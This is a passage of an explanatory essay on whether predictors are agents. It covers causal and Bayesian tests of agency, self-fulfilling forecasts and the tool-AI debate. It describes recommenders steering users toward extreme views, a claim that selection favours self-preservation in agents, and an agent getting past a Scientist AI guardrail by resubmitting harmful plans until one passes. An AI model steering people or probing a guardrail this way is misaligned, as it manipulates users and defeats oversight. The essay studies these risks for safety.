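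The test also distinguishes between the four uses. Suppose the two roads swap effects, so that the High Street now has the freight trains. The model with fixed weights still recommends the High Street on 83% of mornings. Because the retraining loop adapts, it is an agent by this definition, although the network inside it is not. The loop's conditional forecast falls to 50% after one round of new mornings and to 17% after another.

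Kenton and colleagues accept the same result for reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the frozen policy generally isn't. Similarly, a thermostat wired to a cooler instead of a heater would behave as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. A frozen network that plays expert Go therefore fails the test, which is awkward for anyone who has to deal with the network after training ends. A system with frozen weights can still pass, since a language model might recommend the other road as soon as its prompt said that the roads had changed.

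Kenton and colleagues' test can also classify a predictor as an agent. In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts the reward of each action, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic's only objective is accuracy, but the test identifies it as an agent because its predictions would adapt if actions had different effects. Modeling the critic as the only agent would wrongly suggest that the system as a whole has no incentive to influence the reward. The test's result depends on which variables the observer includes and how finely they divide the system.

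### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes a different approach, comparing two descriptions of the same behavior. It describes a system either as a device, which follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an agent, which pursues a goal more or less competently. Each kind of description starts with a probability of one half, which is then updated by Bayes' rule based on what the system does.

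The experiment used a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. The device descriptions were rules such as "turn when facing a wall", and the agent descriptions treated the triangle as trying to reach one of the balloons.

| Movement | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | device | over 100 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | agent | 900 to 1 |
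| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |

The slow trip gave stronger evidence of agency than the direct one because the balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions were unlikely to lead there. The result for random movement is less informative because neither description fits that movement well and the method has no third option.

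Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on the observer's assumptions. On another trip, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. It counted as an agent only if the agent descriptions allowed for a change of goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) traces this dependence to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. The paper also notes that the method was tested only in small grid worlds.

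This comparison can give the opposite result to the causal test. Orseau and colleagues point out that AlphaGo's policy network plays well without any search. A list of its weights would be very long, while "it wants to win at Go" is short, so the comparison favors describing the network as an agent even when its weights are frozen. A thermostat is a borderline case because its two descriptions are about equally simple.

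Kenton and colleagues object that the comparison considers only what a system actually does, so it could count the rock in the pipe as an agent. The comparison is also of little use when there are few possible behaviors. For the commuter choosing between two roads, "takes the High Street" is already as short as any description of a goal.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor can influence the world through its answers alone. Suppose a public forecast of a petrol shortage affects how many drivers fill their tanks early. If the forecast is 50%, a shortage follows half the time. If it is 95%, panic buying causes a shortage 95% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate once published, so accuracy doesn't determine which to give.

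Training can favor a 95% forecast of a shortage over a 50% forecast even when both are accurate. The average logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for wrong forecasts, is 0.20 nats for the 95% forecast and 0.69 for the 50% forecast. If developers publish forecasts and then train on the outcomes, they reward the predictor for causing shortages, because a near-certain shortage is easier to predict. They do this without conditioning on success, and even though the predictor outputs only a number.

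Training only on records that the forecasts could not have affected removes this reward. But the predictor must still give some answer, and that answer will still affect drivers. The separate selection program in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design is meant to fill this gap.

Designers can easily think they have removed such an incentive when they haven't. Kenton and colleagues discuss recommendation systems that might push users toward extreme views to make their clicks more predictable. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. But developers commonly fit such a model to past clicks. If people's reactions to recommendations changed, the fitted model would change too, and so would the recommendations. With a model fitted this way, the system still influences its users in a goal-directed way. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge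 that a user model obtained another way could avoid this, and that the proposal's original diagram does not show which kind was meant.

### The dispute over tool AI

Karnofsky's case for tool AI depends on separating proposing an action from carrying it out, so that a person can compare the action with others or reject it before anything happens. The equivalences between prediction and control leave this protection in place, but they mean that calling a plan a forecast is no reason to trust it more. A plan that a model inferred from past successes needs the same scrutiny as one that a search produced.

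Gwern Branwen replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools tend to become agents, since waiting for a person is slow and systems that choose their own actions can also learn and compute more effectively. His argument doesn't require a sharp boundary between tools and agents, as long as moving towards agency brings an advantage. The commuter gains 0.13 minutes by following the conditional forecast and nearly 0.07 more from retraining, and each step takes little additional programming. The equivalences support his argument by showing how easy it can be to turn a tool into an agent, but they don't show that everyone will do so, since a user may prefer a slower system when a single bad action would do great harm.

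The safety of Scientist AI depends on the system having no goals of its own, so prediction must be separated from planning inside the predictor itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that selection favors self-preservation in agents, and that imitating people may be no safer, since people are agents too. The equivalences do not rule out the kind of predictor it proposes, because a model can contain the information needed for a plan without choosing its answers for their effects. In the petrol example, only a predictor that steers would switch forecasts because the other one had become easier to fulfill. This separation protects against goals that arise in training, but users can still supply goals of their own.

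The paper also proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail around more agentic systems. It could estimate the harm from a proposed action and block the action if the estimate was too high. This keeps the predictor and the planner apart, but together they can still act as a search for harmful plans that the guardrail approves. If the guardrail approves one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that keeps submitting different harmful plans until one passes needs about 1,000 attempts on average. The guardrail's accuracy on a single proposal would then be a poor measure of the combination's safety, so the number of attempts has to be limited too.

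### Safe until someone conditions on success?

There is a reasonable case for this view. When it isn't conditioned on an outcome, a well-calibrated predictor produces harmful plans only about as often as they occur in the situations it describes. It has no added tendency to produce the rare plans that would achieve a goal regardless of the harm. If its training also gives no reward for influencing outcomes, most of the danger comes from what users ask and what they do with the answers. Developers can then restrict extreme conditions and have a person decide whether to act on a forecast.

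One objection is that the data may describe agents, in which case a program that carries out its predictions will do what those agents do. If it predicts a commuter's actions, it will go to the station because she does. The same program would commit fraud if it predicted a fraudster's messages and sent them, even if no one had asked for a fraud that succeeds. A predictor can also cause harm without being conditioned on success if its forecasts are self-fulfilling or if a search arises inside its network.

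The view also offers little protection once a capable predictor is widely available, because adding a condition may take only a sentence, and someone may already have added one. A language model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning has a goal in its weights, even if its user asks only for the next words. The forecasts alone may not reveal this. A model that gives the High Street a 99% probability could have been through three rounds of retraining toward punctuality, or it could be an accurate model of someone who has always preferred the High Street.
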